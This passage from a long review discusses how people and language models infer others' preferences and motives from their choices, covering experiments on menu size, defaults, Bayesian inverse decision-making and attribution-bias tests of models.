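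An extreme feature does give some evidence about why people chose an option. Suppose a fifth of the people considering a city care mainly about weather. If the weather there is glorious, 90% of them move, compared with 30% of everyone else, so 43% of the movers care mainly about weather. If the weather is merely pleasant, only 40% of the weather-lovers move, still compared with 30% of everyone else, and their share of the movers falls to 25%. An observer is therefore right to think a mover is more likely to care mainly about weather when the weather is glorious, but would be wrong about most of the movers if they assumed this of each one.

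Barasz similarly concedes in Dolan's article that some choosers are motivated by the extreme feature. The studies can't show which ones, and they don't measure how often observers are wrong. They establish only that people rely on a cue that can mislead them.

Mistaking someone's motive can also affect later predictions. Someone may have voted for Trump because of his immigration policy or despite it, and the two kinds of voter would probably respond very differently if the next candidate dropped the policy.

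### Defaults, where people do discount

People are better at allowing for the situation when the chooser took a default, the option a person gets by doing nothing. Leong, Yin and McKenzie (2020), in *Exploiting asymmetric signals from choices through default selection*, had 225 undergraduates read about two dinners with a friend. The friend ended up with salad both times, but at one restaurant salad was the default and the friend kept it, while at the other the default was fries and the friend switched. For each dinner, participants rated how much the friend "truly cares about eating healthy" from 1 to 9.

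| Which dinner participants read about first | Friend kept the default salad | Friend switched from fries to salad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad was the default | 5.31 | 7.58 | 2.27 |
| Fries were the default | 5.31 | 6.27 | 0.96 |
| Both orders combined | 5.31 | 6.92 | 1.61 |

Participants gave the friend a rating close to the middle of the scale for keeping the default, whichever dinner came first. They gave higher ratings for switching, and higher still if they had already rated the friend who kept the default. Comparison therefore increased the situation's effect on ratings, as it did with menus of different sizes. The effect also appeared without comparison. For the first dinner each person read about, the ratings were 6.27 for switching and 5.31 for keeping the default.

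Leong and colleagues also describe a 2012 study of organ donation by Davidai, Gilovich and Ross. People who read about a country where residents must sign up to be donors judged donating to be about as altruistic as leaving half one's wealth to charity. Those who read about a country where everyone is a donor unless they opt out compared it to letting others go ahead in line.

People might discount the choice of a default because they follow a simple rule that an active choice is stronger evidence of preference than a passive one, or because they consider whether the default gave the person another reason to choose it. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, tested these explanations against each other with 120 US adults. Participants saw children at school choose between broccoli and chocolate after the parents had marked one with a star as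 a good choice. Participants then rated each child's preference from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more).

| Snack the child took | Parents had picked it | Parents had picked the other |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Chocolate | 3.87 | 3.84 |

A child who took broccoli against the parents' advice seemed to like it much more than one who took it on their advice. For chocolate, the advice made almost no difference. Parents' approval is a good alternative explanation for taking broccoli, but taking chocolate hardly needs one. A simple rule about active choices would have predicted a gap for both foods.

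The chocolate ratings were close to the top of the scale, which could have hidden a gap, so Liu and colleagues repeated the study with a scale from −100 to 100. The gap was about 44 points for broccoli and 4 for chocolate. Their "default" was closer to a recommendation than to a true default, since the children still had to pick up a snack. When they gave the task to children aged seven and eight, the pattern reversed, with a large gap for chocolate and none for broccoli.

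People may discount a constrained choice in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Adults thought that a child who took the broccoli their parents had picked liked broccoli a little more than chocolate. If one child in five really does, and all of those children take the broccoli, the adults are right only if fewer than a quarter of the children who prefer chocolate take it too, and nobody measured that share.

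People can also switch for reasons other than preference. In another experiment, Leong and colleagues found that 76% of people chose to order their salad at the restaurant where fries were the default when they imagined wanting to impress a friend by eating healthily, compared with 12% when they imagined eating alone. People expect an active choice to look better and arrange to make one, so an observer who takes every switch as a sincere preference will sometimes be misled.

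### Options the observer leaves out

Observers learn about a preference by comparing the chosen option with the others. Esade's *How we make sense (and nonsense) of other’s decisions*, which summarises a review by Barasz and Kim, gives the example of a stranger with a bright red backpack in a Hawaiian print. Observers assume that the stranger loves colour and don't consider that the only other backpack may have been fluorescent yellow.

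Ignoring the alternatives would explain both kinds of overreading. An observer who forgets that there were only two side dishes mistakes a slight preference for a strong one. Similarly, looking only at the winning candidate draws attention to the extreme policy and away from what about the loser could have driven voters away. A default is different because the story mentions both the other dish and a reason for ending up with this one. With a short menu, the story gives no such reason, and the observer can allow for the limited choice only by thinking of dishes the restaurant did not serve.

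The evidence for this account is much stronger for menus than for extreme features. Observers changed their predictions when they were made to recall the menu size, which is close to a direct test of attention. For extreme features, Esade's article on the voting paper reports that observers relied on their own view of the feature regardless of what they knew about the chooser's options and preferences. If so, reminding people of the alternatives may not be enough, and the sense of insight an extreme feature produces may be a separate problem.

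### Changes that need only a new prompt

Most of these experiments consist of a short description and a question, so a tester can give them to a language model almost unchanged.

| Change to the prompt | Effect of the matching change in people |
|---|---|
| Describe picks from two and six options together | More sensitivity to menu size |
| Say that the person ranked the options instead of choosing one | More sensitivity to menu size |
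| Ask for the number of options before the prediction | More sensitivity to menu size |
| Say that the person switched to the salad instead of keeping it | Stronger inferred preference |
| Make the default an option the person would want anyway | Little difference between keeping and switching |
| Ask what people would like instead of what they would choose | Smaller commonness fallacy |

The tester should present each menu in a separate conversation, because showing both together hints that the difference between them matters. Asking a model how many options a menu had tests whether it uses information still in its prompt, whereas a person would have to recall the number. For the side dishes, the tester can compare the model's predictions with how much human choosers said they liked the dishes, so only the observers' half of the experiment is needed.

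Testing the effect of extreme features requires a different design, because a tester cannot assign a model its opinion of Florida's climate. The tester can instead describe the weather as glorious in one version and ordinary in another, and ask for the probability that the person moved because of it. A third version could give the same glorious weather to the only other city the person considered. Weather then cannot explain why the person preferred one city to the other, so a model that still names it as the main reason is wrong, whatever the person's tastes.

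## Inferring preferences from 47 choices: people and language models compared

Short menus, defaults and parents' advice all change what a choice reveals, and the experiments so far tested them one at a time. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, instead tested whether a single rule for how people choose could predict what observers infer from 47 different choices. Other researchers later gave the same 47 choices to language models, so this is one of the few tasks on which people and models can be compared directly in how they infer what someone likes.

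### Working back from a choice

In inverse decision-making, an observer starts with a rule for how preferences lead to choices and works back from a choice to the preferences that would make it likely. Jern and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If her box was also the only one with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie and put up with the eggplant.

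The rule gives each item a utility, a number for how much the person likes it, and the utility U of an option is the sum for the items in it. A person with n options picks option j with probability

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_n)]

People usually pick the better option under this rule. Someone choosing between a candy worth 2 and one worth 1 takes the better one 73% of the time. The randomness represents whatever the observer can't see, such as a wish for variety. The observer then uses Bayes' rule, as in the lunch example, to infer the utilities from the choice.

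Suppose a person either loves a candy (utility 2) or merely likes it (utility 1), and the prior probability of loving any given candy is 0.4. If the person takes candy X when nothing else is on offer, the probability that they love X stays at 0.4, because they would take it either way. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas et al., 2014) applies the same reasoning to an experiment in which children watch a character named Squirrel pick the same kind of toy five times. If the pool holds only that kind, the five picks provide no evidence of what Squirrel likes.

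Now suppose the person takes a bag with one X and leaves a bag that holds both A and B. Two candies are usually worth more than one, so this is an unlikely choice for anybody. But someone who loves X would make it 33% of the time, and someone who merely likes X only 16% of the time. The probability that the person loves X therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.58. The same calculation works for other choices:

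| Bag the person took | Bags the person left | Probability that the person loves X |
|---|---|---|
| X | None | 0.40 |
| X, A, B and C | One with D | 0.405 |
| X | One with A | 0.51 |
| X | One with A, another with B | 0.56 |
| X | One with A and B | 0.58 |
| X | One with A, B, C and D | 0.63 |

In the second row, the person took four candies over one, which almost anyone would do whatever they thought of X.

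### How people ranked the choices

Jern and colleagues printed each of the 47 choices on a card and gave the cards to 85 students. For 43 students, the items were candies, and these students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked candy X. For the other 42, the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and this group judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

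The researchers compared the average order with the order a Bayesian observer would produce. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For candies the correlation was 0.98, whether the Bayesian observer ordered the choices by the expected utility of X or by the probability that X was the person's favourite. For shocks the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93. Nobody had adjusted the formula to fit the students' answers.

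Simpler rules did much worse. One scores a choice only by how likely it would be if X were the person's favourite. This is a tempting way to overattribute because it ignores whether the choice would fit other dispositions too. It gives the highest possible score to someone who takes X when there is nothing else, and its ranking correlated −0.51 with the students'. Another rule uses only how surprising the choice was overall, and its ranking correlated 0.74 with theirs.

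People also departed from the Bayesian order on cards that gave no evidence about X. Five cards showed a single bag, and eight showed several bags that all contained X. The students ranked the single-bag cards lower. Jern and colleagues suggest that a single bag makes it obvious that the person had no choice. With several bags, the person does choose something, and some students may have taken that as a slight sign of liking X.

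Individual students varied a good deal around the averages. One student's order correlated 0.90 with the average order for candies and 0.76 for shocks. For 21 of the 39 students in the shock group, a single rule of thumb, such as the number of shocks in the chosen set, fitted better than the Bayesian observer did, though the rule differed among them.

The correlation was 0.98 despite the neglect of menu size in the side-dish experiments, probably because the students had all 47 cards in front of them, and comparing menus reduces that neglect. The task doesn't measure what a student would have concluded from a single card.

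### Language models on the same task

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave the 47 choices to five language models in spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47 at once, so the researchers had the models compare all 1,081 possible pairs and ranked the choices by how many comparisons each won. They shuffled the colours of the candies and the order of everything in the prompt. Each model did the task once when told to think step by step and once when told to give only the answer. The table shows the rank correlation with the average human order.

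| Model | Candies, with reasoning | Candies, answer only | Shocks, with reasoning | Shocks, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o ordered the candy choices almost exactly as people did. On shocks, where people differ more from the Bayesian observer, it was closer to people (0.87) than to the better version of that observer (0.74). Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may share some rules of thumb with people.

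Without reasoning, the results were much worse. GPT-4o's order for candies then correlated more strongly with the rule that uses only surprise (0.77) than with the Bayesian observer (0.59). A surprising choice is sometimes no evidence of liking X. Suppose someone takes a bag with X and A when the other three bags hold X and B, X and C, and X and D. A random chooser would take that bag only a quarter of the time, but every bag contains an X, so the choice doesn't show a preference for X. A model that treats surprise as a sign of liking will still infer one.

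Like the students, the models always had something to compare a choice with. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, came closer to testing what a model infers from choices that all point the same way. They told GPT-4o about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, exchangeable one to one. The prompt said that people preferred 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, and so on, always taking the larger sum. Nearly everyone would do that whichever currency they liked, so the choices are weak evidence of a preference for Tenits. GPT-4o still concluded in every reply that people preferred Tenits. When it then chose between sums of money for itself, it favoured Tenits about as much as in a version where people had given up money to get them.

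The prompt's statement that people "tend to treat them differently" encouraged this mistake by suggesting that there was a preference to find. GPT-4o was also two years old when the paper came out. Still, it drew a confident conclusion from choices that the amounts explain, even though it could rank evidence with a correlation of 0.97.

### Predicting what people will choose

If a model infers preferences from choices, the result depends on how it predicts people will choose. Liu and colleagues tested these predictions separately, using 9,831 problems in which people had picked one of two gambles. A typical problem would be $5 for certain against an even chance of $10 or nothing. The rational standard was expected value, the sum of each payoff times its probability.

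With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions of what a person would choose correlated 0.94 with which gamble had the higher expected value, while people's real choices correlated only 0.48. The predictions correlated 0.61 with the real choices, so they were somewhat accurate, but GPT-4o expected people to follow expected value far more closely than they do. In a trial run of 1,000 problems, GPT-4o with reasoning also gave the same answer to each problem every time, whereas real participants were often split.

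Answers without reasoning were less rational and less accurate. They correlated 0.28 with expected value and 0.48 with the real choices.

Part of this may come from the prompt, which said the person was choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received." That goal favors the option with the higher expected value. The predictions also seem to depend on who is choosing. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey, its predictions correlated less with expected value (0.87, compared with about 0.97 for men and women of various ages) and matched real human choices better (0.63, compared with about 0.54).

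The results also do not show that people would have predicted better. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people, too, expect others to follow expected value more closely than they actually do. A model could have learned that expectation from what people write about each other.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the candy task on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer evidence concerns games and gambles. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared how people and models judged the likely payoffs of 121 games. GPT-5's judgments were closer to game theory and further from people's than those of OpenAI's o3, and it was harder to get GPT-5 to imitate a human novice. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects fifteen studies of strategic games, in which models were mostly fairer or more cooperative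 than people, or closer to the play that game theory recommends.

Two other papers examine the gambles that models take for themselves. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that leading reasoning models choose much as a rational maximiser would. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that newer models come closer to following expected value, and suggests that they simply calculate which option has the higher expected value and choose it.

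GPT-4o chose much as it expected people to choose. When Liu and colleagues asked it to make the choices itself, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, compared with 0.94 for its predictions about people. If newer models also expect people to choose much as the models themselves would, they may expect even more rationality from people than GPT-4o did. But they could have learned to predict people's choices separately from their own, and only a direct test would show whether they have.

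### A correct ranking with the wrong confidence

The effect of overestimating people's rationality becomes clear when the choice rule includes a parameter for how rational they are. Researchers usually multiply each option's utility U by a number β, so that the probability of choosing the option is proportional to exp(β × U). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. The table uses the earlier example of two kinds of candy to show how far a single choice should raise the probability that a person loves X, starting from 0.40.

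| β | How often a person picks a candy worth 2 over one worth 1 | After taking X over A | After taking X over A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| No limit | Always | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Suppose that people choose as in the row for β = 1. An observer who thinks they choose as in the row for β = 3 will report 0.88 where the evidence supports 0.58, and one who thinks people never slip will be certain. Both observers overattribute, even though they take the menu into account and start from a reasonable prior. Overestimating how reliably people choose is therefore a fourth source of overattribution, in addition to the three in the lunch example.

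A ranking test can't detect it. In every row except the first, taking X over A and B together is the stronger evidence, so all of these observers would rank the two choices in the same order. The same problem affects the full experiment. According to Jern and colleagues, an observer who assumes that people always pick the best option would rank the 47 choices almost exactly as their own formula does. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.97 is therefore what one would expect whether the model has well-judged confidence or assumes that people never make mistakes.

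Jern and colleagues ran another experiment to test whether people assume that others always pick the best option or choose noisily, sometimes picking a worse one. Thirty participants compared eight pairs of choices that would be equally informative if people always picked the best option. For example, one person might make a choice once and another might make the identical choice several times. Participants saw the repeated choice as stronger evidence, and in all eight pairs their answers leaned the way a noisy choice rule predicts.

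Liu and colleagues describe people as assuming that others are rational, and conclude that models do the same. But "rational" covers two different standards here. The candy results fit a chooser who often makes mistakes, while the predictions about gambles fit one who almost never does. Liu and colleagues did not give models the eight pairs, which would be an easy way to find out which standard fits a model's inferences about preferences.

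Even those pairs would show only that a model allows for some error, not how much. Jern and colleagues say they can't determine from their data how large people's inferences are. In a separate experiment with 160 participants, they compared the strength of the effect across eight conditions, and none of the 28 pairwise differences was statistically significant. For both people and models, there is good evidence about which choice reveals more, but almost none about how much it reveals.

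Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, studied the same setting in robots that learn a person's goals from their behaviour. They proved that a robot becomes more confident as its assumed β rises, and that when the person makes a mistake, the probability of that act under their true goals falls exponentially with β. If a user picks a dish that they like 2 points less than the best one on the menu, an observer who assumes β = 1 expects someone with the user's real tastes to do this at most 14% of the time. At β = 3 the figure is at most 0.25%, so the observer nearly rules out the user's real tastes because of one careless order.

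In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, assuming too much rationality did more harm than assuming too little. If people choose perfectly, an observer that assumes a low β still counts their true goals among the best explanations, but is less sure of them than it could be. The team therefore advises researchers who can't measure β to guess low. It also measured β by giving people a goal and watching how well they pursued it, and about 20 responses per person were enough for a useful estimate. An assistant can rarely do this with its users, although it could compare what they order with what they later say they enjoyed.

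### When the chooser makes mistakes

A lower β allows for random slips, which tend to cancel out over many choices, but not for mistakes that consistently push in the same direction. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. With each cigarette, an observer who expects only random slips becomes more confident that this person wants to smoke. The observer may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

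Evans and colleagues model temptation by assuming that a reward d steps away is worth its full value divided by 1 + d. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to someone and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. At the start of a walk, the donut shop is four steps away and the café is six. The donut is then worth 6/5, or 1.2, and the meal 10/7, or about 1.4, so the person sets off for the café. The route passes the donut shop, where the donut is worth its full 6 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth 10/3, or about 3.3. The person therefore stops for a donut, and an observer who sees only where people end up concludes that this person prefers donuts.

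In one example, a person goes out to eat three times, ending up with a donut twice and reaching the café once, by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. An observer who allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour makes little sense otherwise. An observer who doesn't allow for it infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is possible. People's judgments are the only standard here, since the person in the example was invented and had no real preference to check.

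False beliefs can mislead an observer just as badly. On the long route to the café, the walker also passes a noodle shop. If that shop is closed and the walker didn't know, they may have set out for noodles and settled for the café. Some participants came up with this explanation themselves. An observer who assumes that people know what is open will infer that the walker likes vegetarian food and miss the possibility that they wanted noodles.

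Forgetting, which Evans and colleagues do not model, affects choices much like a false belief does. A user who forgets that their usual restaurant now has a vegetarian menu, and orders the chicken again, behaves like someone who thinks the menu doesn't exist. An assistant that assumes the user considered every dish will count the order as evidence against a preference for vegetarian food.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes, however much data we have. A user who orders the curry every day might want curry and pick what they want. They might also have no preference and follow a fixed routine, or hate curry and always pick what they like least. All three accounts predict the same orders, so observing more orders can't show which is correct.

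Scientists usually deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because odd accounts like these are simpler than a realistic one, in which a person has particular tastes and ordinary human failings. The observer therefore has to assume something about how people choose that can't be learned from the choices themselves.

People make such assumptions constantly, which is why nobody takes the third account of the curry seriously, and language models have presumably picked up many of them from human writing. A model may therefore still be able to infer preferences, but the proof means that a wrong assumption about people can persist however many of their choices the model observes. Other kinds of evidence help only if the observer makes assumptions about them too. When the smoker says "I want to quit," the remark can outweigh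 a year of smoking if the observer believes people usually mean such things.

One practical response is to estimate preferences and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models that make repeated decisions, such as how much to contribute in each round of a game. Its choice rule has separate settings for how precisely a model follows its preferences, how readily it repeats its last move, how often it plans only one step ahead, and how often it lapses. If habit and preference explain a run of identical moves equally well, the estimate of the preference stays uncertain. The method can allow only for the kinds of mistake that the researchers thought to include.

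## Do language models explain behaviour by character or by situation?

In the candy task, researchers could compare each answer with a formula. Most tests of attribution bias have no such standard. Instead, researchers ask a model why somebody acted a certain way, succeeded or failed, and count how often its explanation cites the person rather than the circumstances.

### Explaining one's own act and someone else's

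*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), an early large test, examined 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 cases per bias, all about managers making decisions. For the fundamental attribution error, each case described a controversial action twice, with the model as the person who had done it and then as an onlooker. Both times, the model used a seven-point scale to respond to the same explanations, some about character and some about the situation. Its bias score was highest if it blamed the situation as the actor and character as the onlooker.

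This is a test of the actor-observer asymmetry, which Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed in 1971. For instance, a student who fails an exam says it was unfair, while a classmate says the student didn't study.

Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random answers averaged 0. GPT-4o scored 0.18. For most of the 30 biases, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If that formula applies here, GPT-4o's score equals a move from 4 to slightly under 5 on the seven-point scale. The same score could also come from a complete reversal in about a fifth of cases and no change in the rest. GPT-4o scored much higher, 0.60, for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number that happens to be in the question. Malberg and colleagues ranked the 30 biases by average score across all models, and the attribution error came eighteenth.

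A model can get a low score without allowing for the situation. A model that attributed behaviour to character in both roles would score 0, even though it would make the error every time. A model that always attributed behaviour to the situation would also score 0.

It is also doubtful that people generally show the asymmetry. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 173 published studies, Bertram Malle found average effects close to zero, between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations. The asymmetry did appear for negative events, but it reversed for positive ones, so people may be explaining events in ways that make themselves look good. It also appeared for hypothetical events. The model test used controversial hypothetical acts, so it tested for the asymmetry where people are most likely to show it. A positive score on that test is weak evidence that a model would show the asymmetry when explaining ordinary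 behaviour.

Even a real difference between the two roles need not be a mistake, because people in both roles can follow Bayes' rule from different starting estimates. Suppose a manager cancels a colleague's project without warning. Careless managers do this 60% of the time, and careful ones 20% of the time, when a deadline forces them to. An onlooker who thinks 30% of managers are careless should conclude that there is a 56% chance this one is. The manager may have good reason, from years of past conduct, to start with an estimate of 10%, which should then rise to 25%.

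A language model playing the manager has no past conduct to draw on, so it can't use this defence. But the prompt asks it to speak as a person who did something controversial, and people in that position often cite circumstances. The score may therefore measure how well GPT-4o imitates people explaining themselves, rather than how it explains behaviour when it isn't playing a role.

### Success, failure and four possible causes

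In a newer test, models explained other people's successes and failures. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave models short statements about, for example, a person who won a national maths competition or failed a programming class. The statements came from 400 templates across ten areas of life, including education, sport, healthcare and law. For each statement, the model chose among four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck.

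The researchers varied who the person was by changing the name and stating a race, religion or nationality. This produced about 140,000 prompts. For each group, they calculated

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to that explanation. A model that gives 0.5 to effort, 0.2 to ability, 0.2 to difficulty and 0.1 to luck has d = 0.4, so it leans towards internal causes.

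The three main models differed a great deal in how they explained successes and failures. Aya-Expanse-8B, the smallest, mostly chose difficulty and luck for both, and chose ability least. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B chose effort most and difficulty least, although Qwen also often attributed failures to luck.

Raj and colleagues then compared three sizes of Llama model, with about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The two smaller models explained outcomes more by luck and difficulty, especially failures, while the largest preferred effort and ability. The largest was also more likely to give external causes for success than for failure. That fits poorly with the paper's general summary that models credit people for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures.

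The three Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in training as well as size. None is close to the strongest models of late 2026, and the trend may not continue. If it does, and newer models give internal causes even more often, whether that is a problem depends on which internal causes they give.

### Effort is not a lasting trait

The psychologist Bernard Weiner, whose work supplied the four explanations, also sorted causes by whether they last:

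| | Lasting | Temporary |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the person | Ability | Effort |
| Outside the person | Difficulty of the task | Luck |

Correspondence bias means inferring a lasting feature of a person, so it concerns the top left cell, but the score d adds together both cells in the top row. The answer "Amina failed because she didn't study enough" raises d without describing what Amina is like in general. She may have been ill that month, or busy with another course.

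The larger models' preference for internal causes was mostly a preference for effort. Llama-3.3-70B consistently chose effort over ability when it explained successes. Effort is a temporary cause, so the results don't show that larger models are quicker to infer lasting traits. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse lasting and temporary causes separately, but anyone could do so with their published data.

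They also say that the questions have no correct answer, because the prompts leave out the circumstances a person would use to decide. "Amina failed her programming class" is consistent with all four explanations. An answer of "low effort" may reflect a harsh judgment or a reasonable view of why students fail programming classes. The answers also varied by area of life. Models tended to attribute success in education and sport to effort, which may partly reflect how much effort matters there.

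A tester could create a correct answer by including how the other students did. Suppose a fifth of the students in a class hardly studied. In an easy class, 60% of them fail, compared with 5% of the others, so 75% of the students who fail hardly studied. In a hard class, 95% of them fail, but so do 80% of the others, so only 23% of the students who fail hardly studied. A model given these figures should be much less confident that a failing student hardly studied if the class is hard. If it gives the same answer for both classes, it has ignored the situation.

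### Whether models treat groups differently

Researchers can compare a model's explanations across groups without knowing which explanation is correct. If a model attributes the same exam result to talent for one student and luck for another, and only their names and nationalities differ, at least one of the answers is flawed.

Raj and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure. When the prompt described one person, Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women received more internal explanations than men from the same groups. White and Black men received mainly external ones. Models often gave internal reasons for the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people, a list that matches no obvious ranking of privilege.

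The researchers also described pairs of people who had both succeeded or both failed. Models more often credited white people for their successes and attributed East Asians' successes to circumstances. Qwen did the latter most strongly. But models also blamed white people more for their failures, and East Asians less. This treatment is unequal, but it isn't simple favouritism, because the models seem to treat white people's results, good or bad, as more their own doing.

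In a third version, an onlooker offered an explanation before the model chose its own. Stating the onlooker's race, religion or nationality changed the model's answers more when the onlooker had blamed luck or difficulty than when they had cited effort or ability.

Some of the statistics are weaker evidence about groups than they seem. For people described alone, 78% to 89% of the results were statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests. Each test checked whether d differed from zero, meaning whether a model leaned one way or the other for a particular group in a particular area of life. A model with d = 0.3 for every group would produce significant results in all of these tests while treating every group the same.

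The wording of the prompt also affects the answer. When the researchers changed "a British" to "who is British", Llama-3.3-70B gave the same answer between 80% and 99% of the time, depending on the nationality and the area of life. A difference between two groups is convincing only if it is larger than the differences that such a trivial change produces.

### Hints about a user's goal or a message's context

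In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026) tried to reduce attribution bias, not just measure it. They had three small open models classify social media posts from disasters. In one task, the model decided whether a post asked for help or offered it. In the other, it chose the post's theme, such as damaged infrastructure or volunteering. Both tasks had correct answers, which were labels from existing datasets.

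During a wildfire in California, for example, someone posted a link for anyone whose horses needed shelter. Llama 3 labelled the post a request for help. When the researchers had it write down the user's goal before answering, it wrote that the user wanted to connect horse owners with a place that could take their animals, and it correctly labelled the post an offer.

For each post, the model first writes a hint, which is the user's goal in the first task and a summary of the post in the second. It then uses the hint to reason about the post and pick a label. The model receives no new facts about the user or the disaster. The table shows macro-F1 scores for English posts. Macro-F1 is 100 for perfect sorting and counts rare and common categories equally.

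| Task and disaster | Llama 3, no hint | Llama 3, hint | Mistral, no hint | Mistral, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking or offering, Lilac fire | 80.8 | 88.7 | 77.6 | 81.8 |
| Asking or offering, Thomas fire | 82.5 | 86.2 | 79.4 | 87.4 |
| Theme, Alberta flood | 74.0 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 82.8 |
| Theme, Colorado flood | 79.4 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 84.8 |

On average, a hint about the user's goal raised the score by about 6 points, and a summary raised it by about 3. The gains were less consistent in other languages, but they included the largest one, when the third model, Gemma, rose from 51.7 to 65.4 on posts in Haitian Creole. Telling a model to remove bias from its answer worked less well, and lowered Mistral's score on the Lilac fire from 77.6 to 74.0.

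Salemi and colleagues interpret the gains as a reduction in "social-attribution bias", which they define as giving uneven weight to the person and the situation. On the first task, they argue that models think too little about the person, which is the reverse of the fundamental attribution error. They asked each model 200 times which kind of cause mattered more for telling requests from offers, and all three models underrated the user's goal.

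A goal also differs from a disposition. The person who posted the link wanted to help horse owners that day, but may or may not be generous in general. Even if the hints work exactly as the researchers believe, they only help the model infer the motive for one act.

A simpler explanation could also account for the gains. Someone's goal in writing a post is nearly the same as whether they are asking for help or offering it, so a model that writes down the goal has nearly completed the task. The researchers could have tested this by swapping the hints, with goals for the theme task and summaries for the other, but they did not report such a test. If the bias explanation is right, the wrong hint should help much less.

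The method could cause harm if an assistant used it to learn about its user. The model always has to name a goal, and the sorting task has no option for posts that could be either a request or an offer. An assistant that writes down a goal for every message will sometimes write down a guess, then reason from it as though the user had said it.

### Orders, pressure and blame

None of these tests varied how free the person was to act, which was the main point of the original essay experiment. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) varied this in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* and tested 32 models, including recent ones. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one of them and picks it anyway. A soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order,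 and the strike injures them. The model then rates how responsible and how blameworthy each of the three is, as high, medium, low or none.

Two psychology experts independently answered the same questions. They agreed on 87% of them, and the researchers kept only those 7,639 questions. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the experts' answers 58% of the time, averaged over four ways of prompting. Random guessing among the four answers would match about 25% of the time.

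A model could reach 58% by being either too harsh or too lenient on the soldier, so the figure doesn't show whether models blame people too much for what they do under orders. To find out, one would have to separate the stories in which people acted freely from the others and check whether the model was too harsh or too lenient in each group.

Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five small models to test whether the person's freedom affected the verdict. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activity whether the person in the story had acted freely. Just before the model answered, they shifted its activity in the direction the classifier associated with acting freely. If the model uses this information as people do, the shift should increase blame or responsibility, and the opposite shift should reduce it. This happened in all five models, but only at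 some stages of processing. Whether the person acted deliberately and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm had more consistent effects.

So these models, at least, have some information about pressure and can use it. People in the essay experiments also noticed the assignment and made some allowance for it, but the debate was over whether they allowed enough. Blame is a poor measure of whether the allowance is sufficient, because it differs from a judgment of character. A reader can excuse a soldier for following an order and still suspect that the soldier is callous.

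### The assigned-essay test with a model as the reader

The obvious next step is to give a model an essay, say that an instructor assigned the position, and ask what the writer really thinks. Nobody appears to have published this test, although a small replication could easily have gone unnoticed. Malberg and colleagues mention this design, from Jones and Harris, as one way to measure the error, but chose the actor and onlooker design. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 well-known psychology studies on GPT-3.5, but not the essay experiment.

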